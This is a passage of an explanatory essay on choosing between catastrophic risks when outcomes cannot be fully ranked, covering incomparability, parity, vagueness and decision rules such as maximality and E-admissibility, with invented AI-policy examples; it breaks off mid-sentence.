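# Choosing Between Catastrophic Risks When Outcomes Cannot Be Fully Ranked

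## What it means that two catastrophes cannot be ranked

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its options are uncertain. Its standard models assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes, so that either one is better or they are equally good. Some philosophers and economists disagree, because they think two outcomes can differ so much in kind that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because governments and companies must choose between policies that expose people to very different disasters.

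Three disasters can serve as examples. In the first, a recoverable catastrophe, a pandemic kills four billion people and the survivors rebuild over a few centuries. In the second, humans go extinct. In the third, an AI takeover, people may survive without control over anything that matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on what people concerned with the long-term future should prioritise, mentions such a takeover, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong aims disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

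Extinction and takeover both bring lost potential, the permanent loss of most of the good future open to humanity. Most people can rank extinction as worse than the pandemic, because it kills more people and also destroys the future. Only someone who expects the future to be bad has a reason to hesitate. Ranking the pandemic against the takeover is much harder, because the pandemic kills half of everyone alive but leaves humanity's prospects roughly intact, while the takeover (in this version) kills nobody but destroys nearly all of the good future. A person can know all this, think about it for a long time, and still be unable to say which is worse.

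### Completeness and the small-improvement test

A ranking is complete if, for any two options, either one is better or the two are exactly equally good. If x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y", then a complete ranking has x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair of options x and y. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. When the ranking represents an agent's preferences, such a pair is called a preferential gap.

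A gap resembles a tie because in both cases the agent finds neither option better, but the small-improvement test can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, traces the idea to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and to a version that Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa in 1958. The test applies to the pandemic and the takeover as follows.

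1. The pandemic is neither better nor worse than the takeover.
2. Sweeten the pandemic, that is, improve it slightly and leave it otherwise the same: a thousand more people survive. The sweetened pandemic is better than the original.
3. The sweetened pandemic is still not better than the takeover.
4. Suppose the original pandemic and the takeover were equal. Equals can stand in for each other in any comparison, so whatever is better than the pandemic is also better than the takeover. The sweetened pandemic would then be better than the takeover, which contradicts step 3.
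5. So the two are not equal. By step 1 neither is better. They are incomparable.

Likewise, souring one option, or making it slightly worse, need not make it worse than the other. A slight change does break a tie, so someone indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny.

Sparing a thousand lives out of four billion is a very small improvement, and a critic may suspect that human judgement is too coarse to register it. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses a challenge to the small-improvement argument and then turns to versions with huge improvements, which seem more promising. For example, if sparing a hundred million people still does not make the pandemic better than the takeover, coarse judgement is a less convincing explanation.

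### Is there a hidden ranking?

The test's conclusion is only as reliable as the judgements it takes as premises. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) distinguishes the usual responses to hard comparisons. Epistemicists hold that the first item is better, the second is better, or the two are equal, though nobody may be able to find out which. Incomparabilists hold that all three claims are false. Others hold that the claims are neither true nor false, because "better" is vague.

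Epistemicists say that there is a correct ranking even when learning more ordinary facts would not reveal it. Nobody knows how long the survivors of a pandemic would take to rebuild, for example, but the comparison stays hard even if we stipulate an answer. Some philosophers of language similarly believe that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On this view, the mistake in steps 1 and 3 is to conclude that something is not so because we cannot tell whether it is.

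If a pandemic with a low death toll is better than the takeover and one with a high toll is worse, completeness implies a crossover point somewhere in between. Suppose the two catastrophes are exactly equal at N deaths. Then a pandemic with one fewer death is better than losing control of the future forever, and a pandemic with one more death is worse, so a difference of two deaths reverses the ranking. Chang's abstract version of the small-improvement argument, which uses careers and dollars, relies on the premise that such tiny changes cannot reverse a comparison between very different things.

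Epistemicists have a good answer to the objection that a single unknowable border is hard to believe in. People who believe in gaps need two borders, one at the toll where the pandemic stops being better than the takeover and another at the higher toll where it starts being worse. Two unknowable borders are no easier to believe in than one. Believers in gaps can say that the borders are blurred, but then they accept vagueness, which may explain why the two catastrophes can't be ranked without any need for a gap.

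Chang also argues that some cases leave no room for ignorance. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea has authority over which tastes better to her. She may judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not beat the coffee either. It is hard to see what hidden truth she could have missed. This argument is persuasive for drinks but helps little with catastrophes, where no one has that kind of authority. For cases without such authority, Chang gives the example of a hiring committee that has studied two candidates' work thoroughly and concludes, on positive evidence, that neither shows more talent. Such judgements are common, and Chang thinks the epistemicist must explain why people would get them wrong so systematically. But nobody has examined a lost future as the committee examined the candidates' work, so the epistemicist reply is stronger for extinction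 and takeover than for drinks.

A different argument for a hidden ranking comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue that every comparative expression in natural language, including "better", obeys completeness whenever it applies to both items. They start from principles that most of their opponents accept. One of these is that if x is F, and y is at least as F as x, then y is F too. Suppose that one outcome is terrible and another is not. It seems to follow that the first is more terrible. The principle alone implies only that the second is not at least as terrible as the first, but together with completeness it implies that the first is more terrible.

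This may be right about the English word "better", but an agent can make decisions without relying on that word. Dorr and colleagues grant that people can stipulate incomplete relations, as when logicians use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". "Better on every standard I find acceptable" is another such relation, and an agent can be guided by it whatever "better" turns out to mean in English.

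### Vagueness, parity and missing units

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that vagueness accounts for all the gaps. He uses supervaluation, on which a vague word has many admissible sharpenings and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on every one of them. As the pandemic's toll rises, it passes from definitely better than the takeover to definitely worse. Each sharpening of "better" gives a complete ranking, but in between, some rank the pandemic as better and others the takeover. Nothing settles which sharpening is right, so it is neither true nor false that the pandemic is better. Broome contrasts this soft gap with a hard gap, in which it is definitely false that either is better and definitely false that they are equal.

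Broome's older argument against hard gaps used what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is unsettled whether Y is better than X, that asymmetry makes Y definitely better. Broome now accepts that the principle fails in general, because of a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. When France is compared with Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, and therefore definitely large. When France is compared with China, it implies the opposite, that France is definitely not large.

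Broome falls back on an argument from gradation. As the pandemic's toll drops, the pandemic should compare steadily better with the takeover. Vagueness explains this improvement because more sharpenings favour the pandemic at each lower toll, whereas a hard gap does not, because every toll inside it has the same status. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability and shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of gap. Everyone agrees that "better" is vague, but whether vagueness fully explains why the two catastrophes cannot be ranked remains open.

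Chang objects in *Hard Choices* that if a vague comparison makes it indeterminate what one should choose, then it is always rational to choose arbitrarily, and that this misses what is hard about a hard choice. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between a takeover and four billion deaths would seem to misunderstand the situation. But the coin toss may seem wrong only because so much is at stake, an explanation Broome can also accept.

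Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation that she proposes may hold when the usual three all fail. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a dreadful one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the dreadful sculptor, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they are on a par.

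The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, says this is the argument's flaw: "is comparable with" is itself vague, and Chang's defence of its precision fails. The issue is less pressing for decisions than it seems, because parity, like a plain gap, violates completeness and passes the small-improvement test, so "incomparable" in the sense defined above covers both. Dorr and colleagues adopt the same convention and count Chang as a believer in incomparability, although she would call pairs that are on a par comparable.

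Two values are incommensurable when no single unit measures both, but options involving them may still be comparable. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses "incommensurable" for what are here called incomparable options.) Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against inferring that things cannot be ranked because they share no unit, since people can put things in order without measuring the distances between them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, an easy choice even though the goods have nothing in common. Wang adds that incomparability holds between options, not objectives. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may find the two bundles incomparable, and the difference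 between apples and oranges does not determine which. So even if deaths and lost futures share no unit, it does not follow that any two catastrophes are incomparable.

### Sets of values and sets of probabilities

A single value function assigns each outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function ranks every pair of outcomes. A set of several functions can leave some pairs unranked. The economist Amartya Sen described the basic construction, the intersection of orderings, which starts with several complete rankings and keeps only the comparisons on which all of them agree. If the rankings conflict over two outcomes, the resulting partial ranking does not compare them.

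Robert Aumann extended utility theory to incomplete preferences in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, an agent with gaps still has a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. The converse fails, because a higher number may also reflect nothing but a gap, and so the function does not let anyone recover the preferences. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok closed this hole in 2004 by using a set of functions. Let p and q be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If preferences are continuous and satisfy independence (mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order), then there is a set U such that

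p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. With one function in U, up to a change of scale, preferences are complete. With functions that disagree, there are gaps.

A decision maker's valuation set is the set of all value functions they regard as acceptable. For deaths and lost potential, it can be described by a range of exchange rates. The exchange rate w is the number of billions of premature deaths judged as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of lost potential. In an example with invented numbers, a government has two options. Delay postpones advanced AI, and one billion people die prematurely because they lack the medicine it would have brought. Proceed avoids those deaths but adds three percentage points to the chance of lost potential. The government accepts every w from 0.1 to 1.

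Proceed is then as bad as 3 × w billion deaths, or between 0.3 and 3 billion. Delay causes 1 billion. Proceed is better if w is below 1/3 and Delay is better if w is above it, so neither is better on every acceptable rate. Reducing Delay's toll to 0.9 billion still leaves the ranking dependent on w, as the small-improvement test requires. Larger changes can settle the comparison. Delay would be better on every acceptable rate if it caused only 0.2 billion deaths, and worse on every rate if it caused 4 billion.

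Imprecise beliefs can produce the same pattern. A credal set, or representor, is the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise state of belief. If w is fixed at 0.5 and the evidence supports any figure from one to six percentage points for the risk that Proceed adds, then Proceed is as bad as anywhere from 0.5 billion to 3 billion deaths, depending on the figure used. Proceed is again worse than Delay on some of these figures and better on others.

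The two gaps have a similar formal structure but different sources. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) prove representation theorems for incomplete preferences that use a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, though often one of the sets needs only one member. They interpret a set of probabilities as a lack of confidence about how likely things are, and a set of utilities as a lack of confidence about tastes, perhaps because the agent has not had time to think them through. Better tests of AI systems could narrow the risk range of one to six points, but they would not narrow the range for w, because no test of a machine shows how bad it is to lose the future. When both sets are wide, the gaps grow, because an option is better only if it is better on every pairing of an acceptable value function with an acceptable probability function. With w between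 0.1 and 1 and a risk between one and six points, Proceed is as bad as somewhere between 0.1 billion and 6 billion deaths, depending on the pairing.

The meaning of the valuation set depends on the earlier dispute. Broome can read each value of w as a sharpening of "better". A defender of parity should be more careful. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that representing value by intervals is incompatible with parity, and a range of rates gives each option an interval of values. The defender can still use the set to record which comparisons fail. The epistemicist reading makes the largest practical difference. If one value of w is correct but unknown, an agent can assign probabilities to the candidates and take an average, which makes Delay and Proceed comparable again. On the other readings, there is no correct value to assign probabilities to. The average also depends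 entirely on how the agent distributes probability over w, and people who cannot say which catastrophe is worse are not well placed to choose that distribution. This weakens the argument that even a small credence in epistemicism should decide the matter because the other readings give no guidance.

A menu is the set of options available to an agent at one time, and the permissible set contains the options in the menu that a decision rule allows. If the ranking is complete, a familiar rule permits any option that is at least as good as every other option in the menu. If the ranking has gaps, there may be no such option. For example, neither Delay nor Proceed is at least as good as the other. Sen therefore distinguished optimizing, which requires an option at least as good as all the others, from maximizing, which requires only that no available option be better. Maximizing permits both Delay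 and Proceed. On larger menus, rules such as interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can differ in which options they permit.

### Mass death against lost potential

The best reason to expect a gap in the ranking between mass death and lost potential is that they seem bad on different grounds. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters. Some appeal to the enormous number of flourishing lives the future could hold. Others think humanity is an existing thing of value that deserves conserving, and still others care about which values will govern the future.

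These accounts imply different exchange rates, and even differ on which disasters count. On the conserving view, a takeover that keeps people alive in recognisable form saves part of what matters. If what matters is which values govern, it may save almost nothing. Mogensen also discusses writers who think extinction might be good. David Benatar claims that it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of what humans do to animals.

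Premature deaths and lost potential are also hard to rank because they differ in structure. A premature death is a loss to someone who exists and has a claim against it, whereas much of lost potential consists of lives that never begin. John Rawls held that one person's hardship cannot be compensated by another person's benefit, and anyone who agrees will doubt that future happiness can simply make up for present deaths. A milder version of this problem arises in public policy. Boot (2017) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's worry that, when policies serve different kinds of goods, there seems to be no scale for measuring their contributions to the common good.

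None of this proves incomparability. Someone who admires large populations and someone who wants to conserve humanity may disagree even though each has a complete ranking. Doubts about compensation can also lead to a ranking that puts deaths first. The argument for incomparability needs a single evaluator who, after reflection, finds several accounts acceptable and thinks that no further fact determines which to choose. Many thoughtful people fit that description, though not everyone does.

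The most obvious objection to incomparability is that some comparisons are clear. One premature death is less bad than a takeover that ruins the whole future. Four billion deaths are worse, on nearly any view, than a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of such a takeover. Chang observes that goods supposedly too different to compare can usually be compared when one is a trivial instance of its kind and the other is an outstanding instance of its own. Her point defeats the claim that mass death and lost potential can never be compared, but it does not rule out incomparability in particular cases. A valuation set predicts this pattern, with clear verdicts at the extremes and none in the middle.

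Writers on the long-term future also weigh very different catastrophes against one another on a single scale, apparently without trouble. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. It splits an action's impact into two parts, (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b). Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts mark the action x and the baseline b. If K_b is 1, the world government gains 0.01 × 1 from the lower risk and loses 1 × 0.05 from the poorer future. The net loss is 0.04, so Forethought concludes that the government is the worse option.

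The calculation shows that people can measure extinction and a disappointing future on the same scale, at least if they judge both by the quality of the long run. But it compares only losses of potential. It does not count the deaths bioterrorists would cause as a separate harm, so it does little to show how many premature deaths would be as bad as losing a percentage point of potential.

The most direct way to get a complete ranking is to accept one account of value and apply it strictly. Suppose lost potential means that a million billion good lives never begin, and that each of these counts as much as a premature death. Then one percentage point of risk is as bad as ten thousand billion deaths, w is 10,000, and Proceed is far worse than Delay. This ranking is only as secure as the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that the future would be good, and Mogensen notes that even Derek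 Parfit, who leaned towards optimism, wrote only that humanity's descendants "might" make it so.

How often catastrophes are incomparable therefore depends on which exchange rates belong in the valuation set. The range from 0.1 to 1 was modest. If the set also included the rate of 10,000 and the pessimists' negative rates, then in almost every trade-off between deaths and lost potential, neither option would be better.

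## Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

With only two options, such as Delay and Proceed, either one is better across the whole range of exchange rates or both are permissible. With three or more, an option can lose to one rival at low exchange rates and to a different rival at high ones, so that it is never the best option even though no single rival beats it throughout the range. Maximality permits choosing such an option and E-admissibility forbids it. Most of the dispute between supporters of the two rules concerns options of this kind. Interval dominance is cruder and forbids even less than maximality.

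### The three rules

Let a standard be a pair of one acceptable value function and one acceptable probability function, and let S be the set of all acceptable standards. V_s(a) is the expected value of option a under standard s. Assume that the menu is finite and that each option has a lowest and a highest expected value across S.

- Interval dominance forbids a if some option b has V_t(b) > V_s(a) for every s and every t in S.
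- Maximality forbids a if some option b has V_s(b) > V_s(a) for every s in S.
- E-admissibility forbids a if, for every s in S, some option b has V_s(b) > V_s(a).

The three rules can be compared using a committee in which each member holds one of the standards. E-admissibility permits exactly those options that at least one member ranks first, alone or tied. Maximality forbids an option only if every member would replace it with the same rival. Interval dominance has a stricter condition for forbidding an option. The lowest score any member gives some rival must be higher than the highest score any member gives the option, so that the option's interval of scores lies wholly below the rival's.

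Interval dominance is not credited to any one well-known author. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, a comparison of the main rules, refers readers for it to a paper on diagnosing dementia from incomplete test results. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, discusses a stricter rule that he attributes to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. This rule permits an option only if its worst expected value is at least as high as the best expected value of every rival. Because the intervals usually overlap, it often permits nothing.

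Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, traces the term "maximal" to Sen's work in social choice theory and notes that the statistician Peter Walley later used it for choices under imprecise probabilities. Sen's reasons for accepting maximal options go beyond probability. One is what Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. If Ashraf has thought hard and still cannot rank the two outcomes, he may reasonably prevent either one, but he may not choose something worse than both.

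E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") is Levi's rule, though Troffaes also finds it in a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues find a precursor in Savage's discussion of group decisions, which fits the picture of a committee (*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*).

### Five policies for AI

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how the rules work. A government can choose among five policies for AI development. Race removes every restriction on developers. Fast requires brief safety tests. Staged makes developers show that each generation of systems is safe before they train the next. Pause halts the most advanced work for many years, and Ban prohibits it indefinitely. As with Delay and Proceed, more people die under the slower policies, but the chance of lost potential is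 lower.

Each policy has d billion expected premature deaths and a chance of r percentage points of lost potential. Its loss, in billions of deaths, is

loss = d + w·r,

where w is the exchange rate. The government accepts every w from 0.1 to 0.5, a narrower range than the one used for Delay and Proceed. Lower losses are better.

| Policy | d | r | Loss at w = 0.1 | Loss at w = 0.5 | Rules that permit it |
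|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 | 9 | 1.85 | 5.45 | Interval dominance |
| Fast | 1 | 8 | 1.80 | 5.00 | All three |
| Staged | 2.2 | 5 | 2.70 | 4.70 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| Pause | 3 | 2 | 3.20 | 4.00 | All three |
| Ban | 4 | 1 | 4.10 | 4.50 | None |

Interval dominance forbids any policy whose minimum loss is greater than another policy's maximum loss. Pause has the lowest maximum loss, 4.0, so the rule forbids only Ban, whose minimum loss is 4.1.

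Maximality also forbids Ban, because Ban's loss minus Pause's is 1 − w, which is positive throughout the range. It forbids Race too, because Race's loss minus Fast's is w − 0.05, so Fast is better at every rate above 0.05. Race saves 50 million lives compared with Fast but adds a percentage point of risk, and even at the lowest acceptable rate that point is as bad as 100 million deaths. Interval dominance does not forbid Race, because it compares Race's loss at one rate with Fast's loss at another. For a range that starts at 0.1, it would forbid Race only if the range ended below about 0.106.

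Staged survives maximality because every rival does worse than Staged at some acceptable rate:

- Staged beats Fast if w is above 0.4.
- Staged beats Pause if w is below about 0.27.
- Staged beats Race if w is above about 0.31, and beats Ban if w is below 0.45.

But Staged beats Fast only when w is above 0.4 and beats Pause only when w is below 0.27, so it never beats both. Fast has the lowest loss of all five policies up to w = 1/3, and Pause has the lowest above that. Staged comes closest to being best at w = 1/3, where its loss is about 3.87 billion deaths, 200 million more than the roughly 3.67 billion for Fast and Pause. E-admissibility therefore permits only Fast and Pause.

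Interval dominance and maximality can be checked using only the two ends of the range of w. Losses, and the differences between them, are linear in w, so a policy that beats another at both ends also beats it everywhere in between. E-admissibility must also be checked between the ends. If Staged had caused 1.9 billion deaths instead of 2.2 billion, it still would not have been best at either end, but at w = 1/3 its loss of about 3.57 would have been the lowest of the available policies.

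### How the rules are nested

In the example, every policy that E-admissibility permits is also permissible under maximality, and every policy that maximality permits is also permissible under interval dominance. The definitions guarantee this for any menu. Suppose interval dominance forbids a. Then some b beats a for every pair of standards s and t, including the pairs in which s and t are the same, so b beats a under every standard and maximality forbids a. Now suppose maximality forbids a. Then the same b beats a under every standard, so under every standard something beats a, and E-admissibility forbids it. In symbols, with C for the permissible set of a menu A,

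C_E(A) ⊆ C_M(A) ⊆ C_ID(A).

The reverse inclusions fail, as Staged and Race show. Maximality and E-admissibility differ in the order of "some" and "every". An option is E-admissible if some single evaluation in the set ranks it at least as high as every alternative. It is maximal if, for every alternative, some evaluation in the set ranks it at least as high as that alternative, and the evaluation can differ from one alternative to the next.

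Each of the three rules permits at least one option from any finite menu. Some option is best under any given standard, so E-admissibility permits it, and the other two rules permit everything that E-admissibility does. If S contains only one standard, all three rules amount to maximizing expected value. Removing standards from S can shrink each rule's set of permissible options but never enlarge it, which Troffaes counts in favour of these rules. For example, suppose further reflection leads the government to reject every rate above 0.25. Fast then beats every other policy at every remaining rate, so maximality and E-admissibility permit only Fast. Interval dominance still permits Race, Fast and Staged.

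Maximality and E-admissibility agree on any menu of two options, because each option has only one rival. They also agree when the menu includes every lottery over its members and the set S of probability functions is convex and closed. S is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues credit this second result to Walley and show that it can fail when S is not closed. In their example, S lacks part of its boundary, and an option is maximal although no probability function in S makes it best, even when the agent may choose any lottery.

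Troffaes works through an example with six gambles that provides a useful check on the results for the five policies. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and nothing more is known about that probability. The agent has a single value function, so the probability of heads takes the place of w from the policy example. Higher payoffs are better.

| Gamble | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
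|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Interval dominance forbids only gamble 4, whose best expected payoff of 2.30 is below the 2.35 that gamble 5 guarantees. Maximality also forbids gamble 6, because gamble 1 beats it at every probability of heads below 75%. E-admissibility also forbids gamble 5. Gamble 3 beats it if heads is more likely than 35%, and gamble 2 beats it if heads is less likely than about 41%, so at least one of them beats it at every probability. The permissible sets are {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}, respectively.

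Gamble 4 corresponds to Ban, Gamble 5 to Staged and Gamble 6 to Race. Γ-maximin picks Gamble 5, so a worst-case rule can recommend an option that is never best.

### The cost of computing them

Checking five policies with one exchange rate requires only arithmetic. In larger problems, many probabilities are uncertain at once, and each check requires a computer to search all acceptable probability functions for the one that minimizes or maximizes an expected value or the difference between two expected values. The number of searches depends on the rule.

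For n options, maximality needs up to n² − n searches because it compares every option with every other. Interval dominance needs only 2n − 1 if, as Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) do in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, we first find the option with the highest guaranteed expected value and then compare every other option with it.

Checking a menu of n options for E-admissibility takes only n searches, because one search per option can establish whether any acceptable probability function makes that option at least as good as all its rivals. Kikuti and colleagues report that people mistakenly thought E-admissibility was the hardest of the three to check, an impression it gives because it concerns the whole menu at once. A menu of 1,000 options would need 1,000 searches for E-admissibility, 1,999 for interval dominance and up to 999,000 for maximality.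 Each search for E-admissibility is harder, because it must satisfy a separate constraint for every rival, but computational effort still gives no general reason to prefer maximality.

Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a first pass. It takes little computation and, by the inclusions, never discards an option that a stricter rule would permit. It is less useful for plans that unfold in steps, because backward reasoning can fail under it.

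### Consistency from one menu to another

Decision theorists also judge rules by how their verdicts change when options are added to or removed from the menu. Sen's condition α requires that any option a rule permits remain permitted when other options are removed. In Bradley's example, a diner chooses chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak when the waiter says the fish has run out. It is hard to see why losing a dish the diner did not want should make chicken a worse choice.

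Sen's condition γ requires that if a rule permits an option from menu A and also from menu B, it must permit that option from the combined menu A ∪ B. For example, someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are available.

Interval dominance and maximality satisfy both conditions. Each permits the options that nothing on the menu beats, where "beats" is a relation between two options (for maximality, "better under every acceptable standard"). Whether one option beats another does not depend on what else is available, so if nothing in A beats an option and nothing in B beats it, then nothing in A ∪ B does. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites Sen's result that α and γ together characterize the rules that pick the maximal elements of a single relation.

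E-admissibility satisfies α, because an option that is best on a large menu under some standard is still best under that standard when rivals disappear. It violates γ, as Staged shows:

- From {Fast, Staged}, it permits Staged, which is better if w is above 0.4.
- From {Staged, Pause}, it permits Staged, which is better if w is below about 0.27.
- From {Fast, Staged, Pause}, it forbids Staged, which is never best.

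So no relation between pairs of policies can reproduce the results of E-admissibility. A government that only compared policies two at a time would never discover why E-admissibility rules out Staged.

This does not mean that the government has to evaluate a huge menu all at once. Path independence is the condition that it makes no difference whether an agent applies a rule to a whole menu or first splits the menu into batches, applies the rule to each, and then applies it again to the survivors. Formally,

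C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

E-admissibility satisfies path independence on finite menus. Under any standard, the best option overall is also the best in its own batch, so it survives the first round and wins the second. For example, one office might review Race, Fast and Staged while another reviews Pause and Ban. The first office keeps Fast and Staged, the second keeps Pause, and the final review keeps Fast and Pause. If the first office had reviewed Race, Staged and Pause instead, it would have eliminated Staged in the first round, but the final result would have been the same. Maximality and interval dominance are also path independent because the relations they use are transitive.

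All three rules violate a further condition, β, which requires that if a rule permits two options from a menu, it must either permit both or forbid both if more options are added. Each rule permits both Staged and Ban when these are the only policies, but forbids Ban and still permits Staged when Pause is added. Bradley does not regard violations of β as a flaw, because the condition makes sense only if a single scale measures all the options. When the ranking has gaps, a new option may rule out one permissible option but not another, much as the sweetened pandemic beats the original pandemic but not the takeover.

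### E-admissibility against maximality

Condition γ seems to favour maximality, and Bradley, who accepts γ but not β, prefers maximality to E-admissibility. An official who has chosen Staged can challenge critics to name a better policy. They cannot name Fast, because Staged is better than Fast at some acceptable rates, and they cannot name Pause for a similar reason. Under maximality, a critic must name one particular policy that is better, which is how people normally show that a choice was a mistake.

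Levi replies that we should expect violations of γ when the standards disagree. Permission to choose Staged over Fast depends on rates above 0.4, and permission to choose it over Pause depends on rates below 0.27. No rate supports both, so the two permissions need not imply permission to choose Staged when all three options are available. This explanation is convincing. The diner example makes γ look compelling only because we imagine that the same tastes led to steak both times.

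Levi argues for E-admissibility by analogy with belief. Just as nobody should accept a claim they have ruled out, nobody should choose an option that no acceptable standard ranks as best. A defender of maximality will reject the analogy because it assumes that a choice must be best under some standard, which is the point in dispute.

Two examples make Levi's case more effectively. In the first, an agent may take a bet that wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, take the mirror image of that bet, or decline both. Every probability for the hypothesis is acceptable. The expected values of the two bets always add up to $10, so at least one bet is worth $5 or more, and declining is never best. The second example changes the amounts so that each bet wins $45 or loses $55. If the hypothesis has a probability of one half, each bet has an expected loss of $5, and declining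 is best. E-admissibility therefore forbids declining only in the first example. Maximality permits all three options in both examples, because no option beats another under every probability.

The two versions of Staged differ in the same way. At 2.2 billion deaths Staged is never best, and at 1.9 billion it is best for intermediate exchange rates. Maximality permits both versions because it depends only on which policy in each pair is better at each rate, not on the size of the difference. A government that knows how much worse Staged is than its best rival at each rate should presumably use that information.

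The strength of this consideration depends on what the valuation set represents. Suppose first that the epistemicists are right and one unknown rate w is correct. Then Staged is not the best policy, whatever w is. Uncertainty about w doesn't change this. If the government assigns probabilities to the rates and averages them, the average is itself a rate between 0.1 and 0.5, and at that rate Fast or Pause beats Staged.

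Broome's view that gaps are due to vagueness leads to a similar result. On every sharpening of "better", some available policy is better than Staged. It is therefore definitely true that some available policy is better than Staged, even though neither Fast nor Pause is definitely better than it. This is a good reason to forbid a government from choosing Staged.

Maximality is much easier to defend if there are hard gaps. It is then false that Fast is better than Staged, and false that Pause is, so nothing on the menu is better than Staged. Staged is still not optimal in Sen's sense, but neither are Fast and Pause, so this does not count against Staged in particular. The exchange rates then only show which comparisons fail, and it means little that Fast comes first at some of them.

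The usual reply to the defender of hard gaps is that a coin flip between Fast and Pause beats Staged at every acceptable rate. Troffaes gives a parallel argument against gamble 5. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are available, which would make the two rules agree. Levi rejects maximality but does not rely on this assumption. He thinks menus rarely contain every lottery over their members, and points out that if they always had to, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Bradley asks why an agent choosing from one menu should care that an option would be a bad choice from a larger one.

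Supporters of both rules accept that choosing from a permissible set may require a further step. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which discusses models used in health economics, notes that set-valued rules such as maximality and E-admissibility need an additional convention for selecting or reporting before they produce a single number. Levi and Walley both allow a second criterion to choose among the permissible options. Walley would apply it to Fast, Staged and Pause, and if the criterion were minimax regret, it would select Staged. Levi would apply it only to Fast and Pause, so no second criterion could select Staged.

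## Whether maximality permits too much

Maximality forbids two of the five AI policies, Race and Ban, but only because the uncertainty in the example is small. The exchange rate w runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and every death toll and risk is a known number. If the probabilities are imprecise too, the rule forbids less, and with a wide enough credal set it forbids almost nothing. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the rule, and others think it shows how little anyone knows about the long-run effects of their choices.

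### Two charities

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets that cost about $4.50, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves the life of a young child for roughly $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to find out where money does the most good, think a donor with no special ties should pay for the nets. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer either charity. The argument has four premises:

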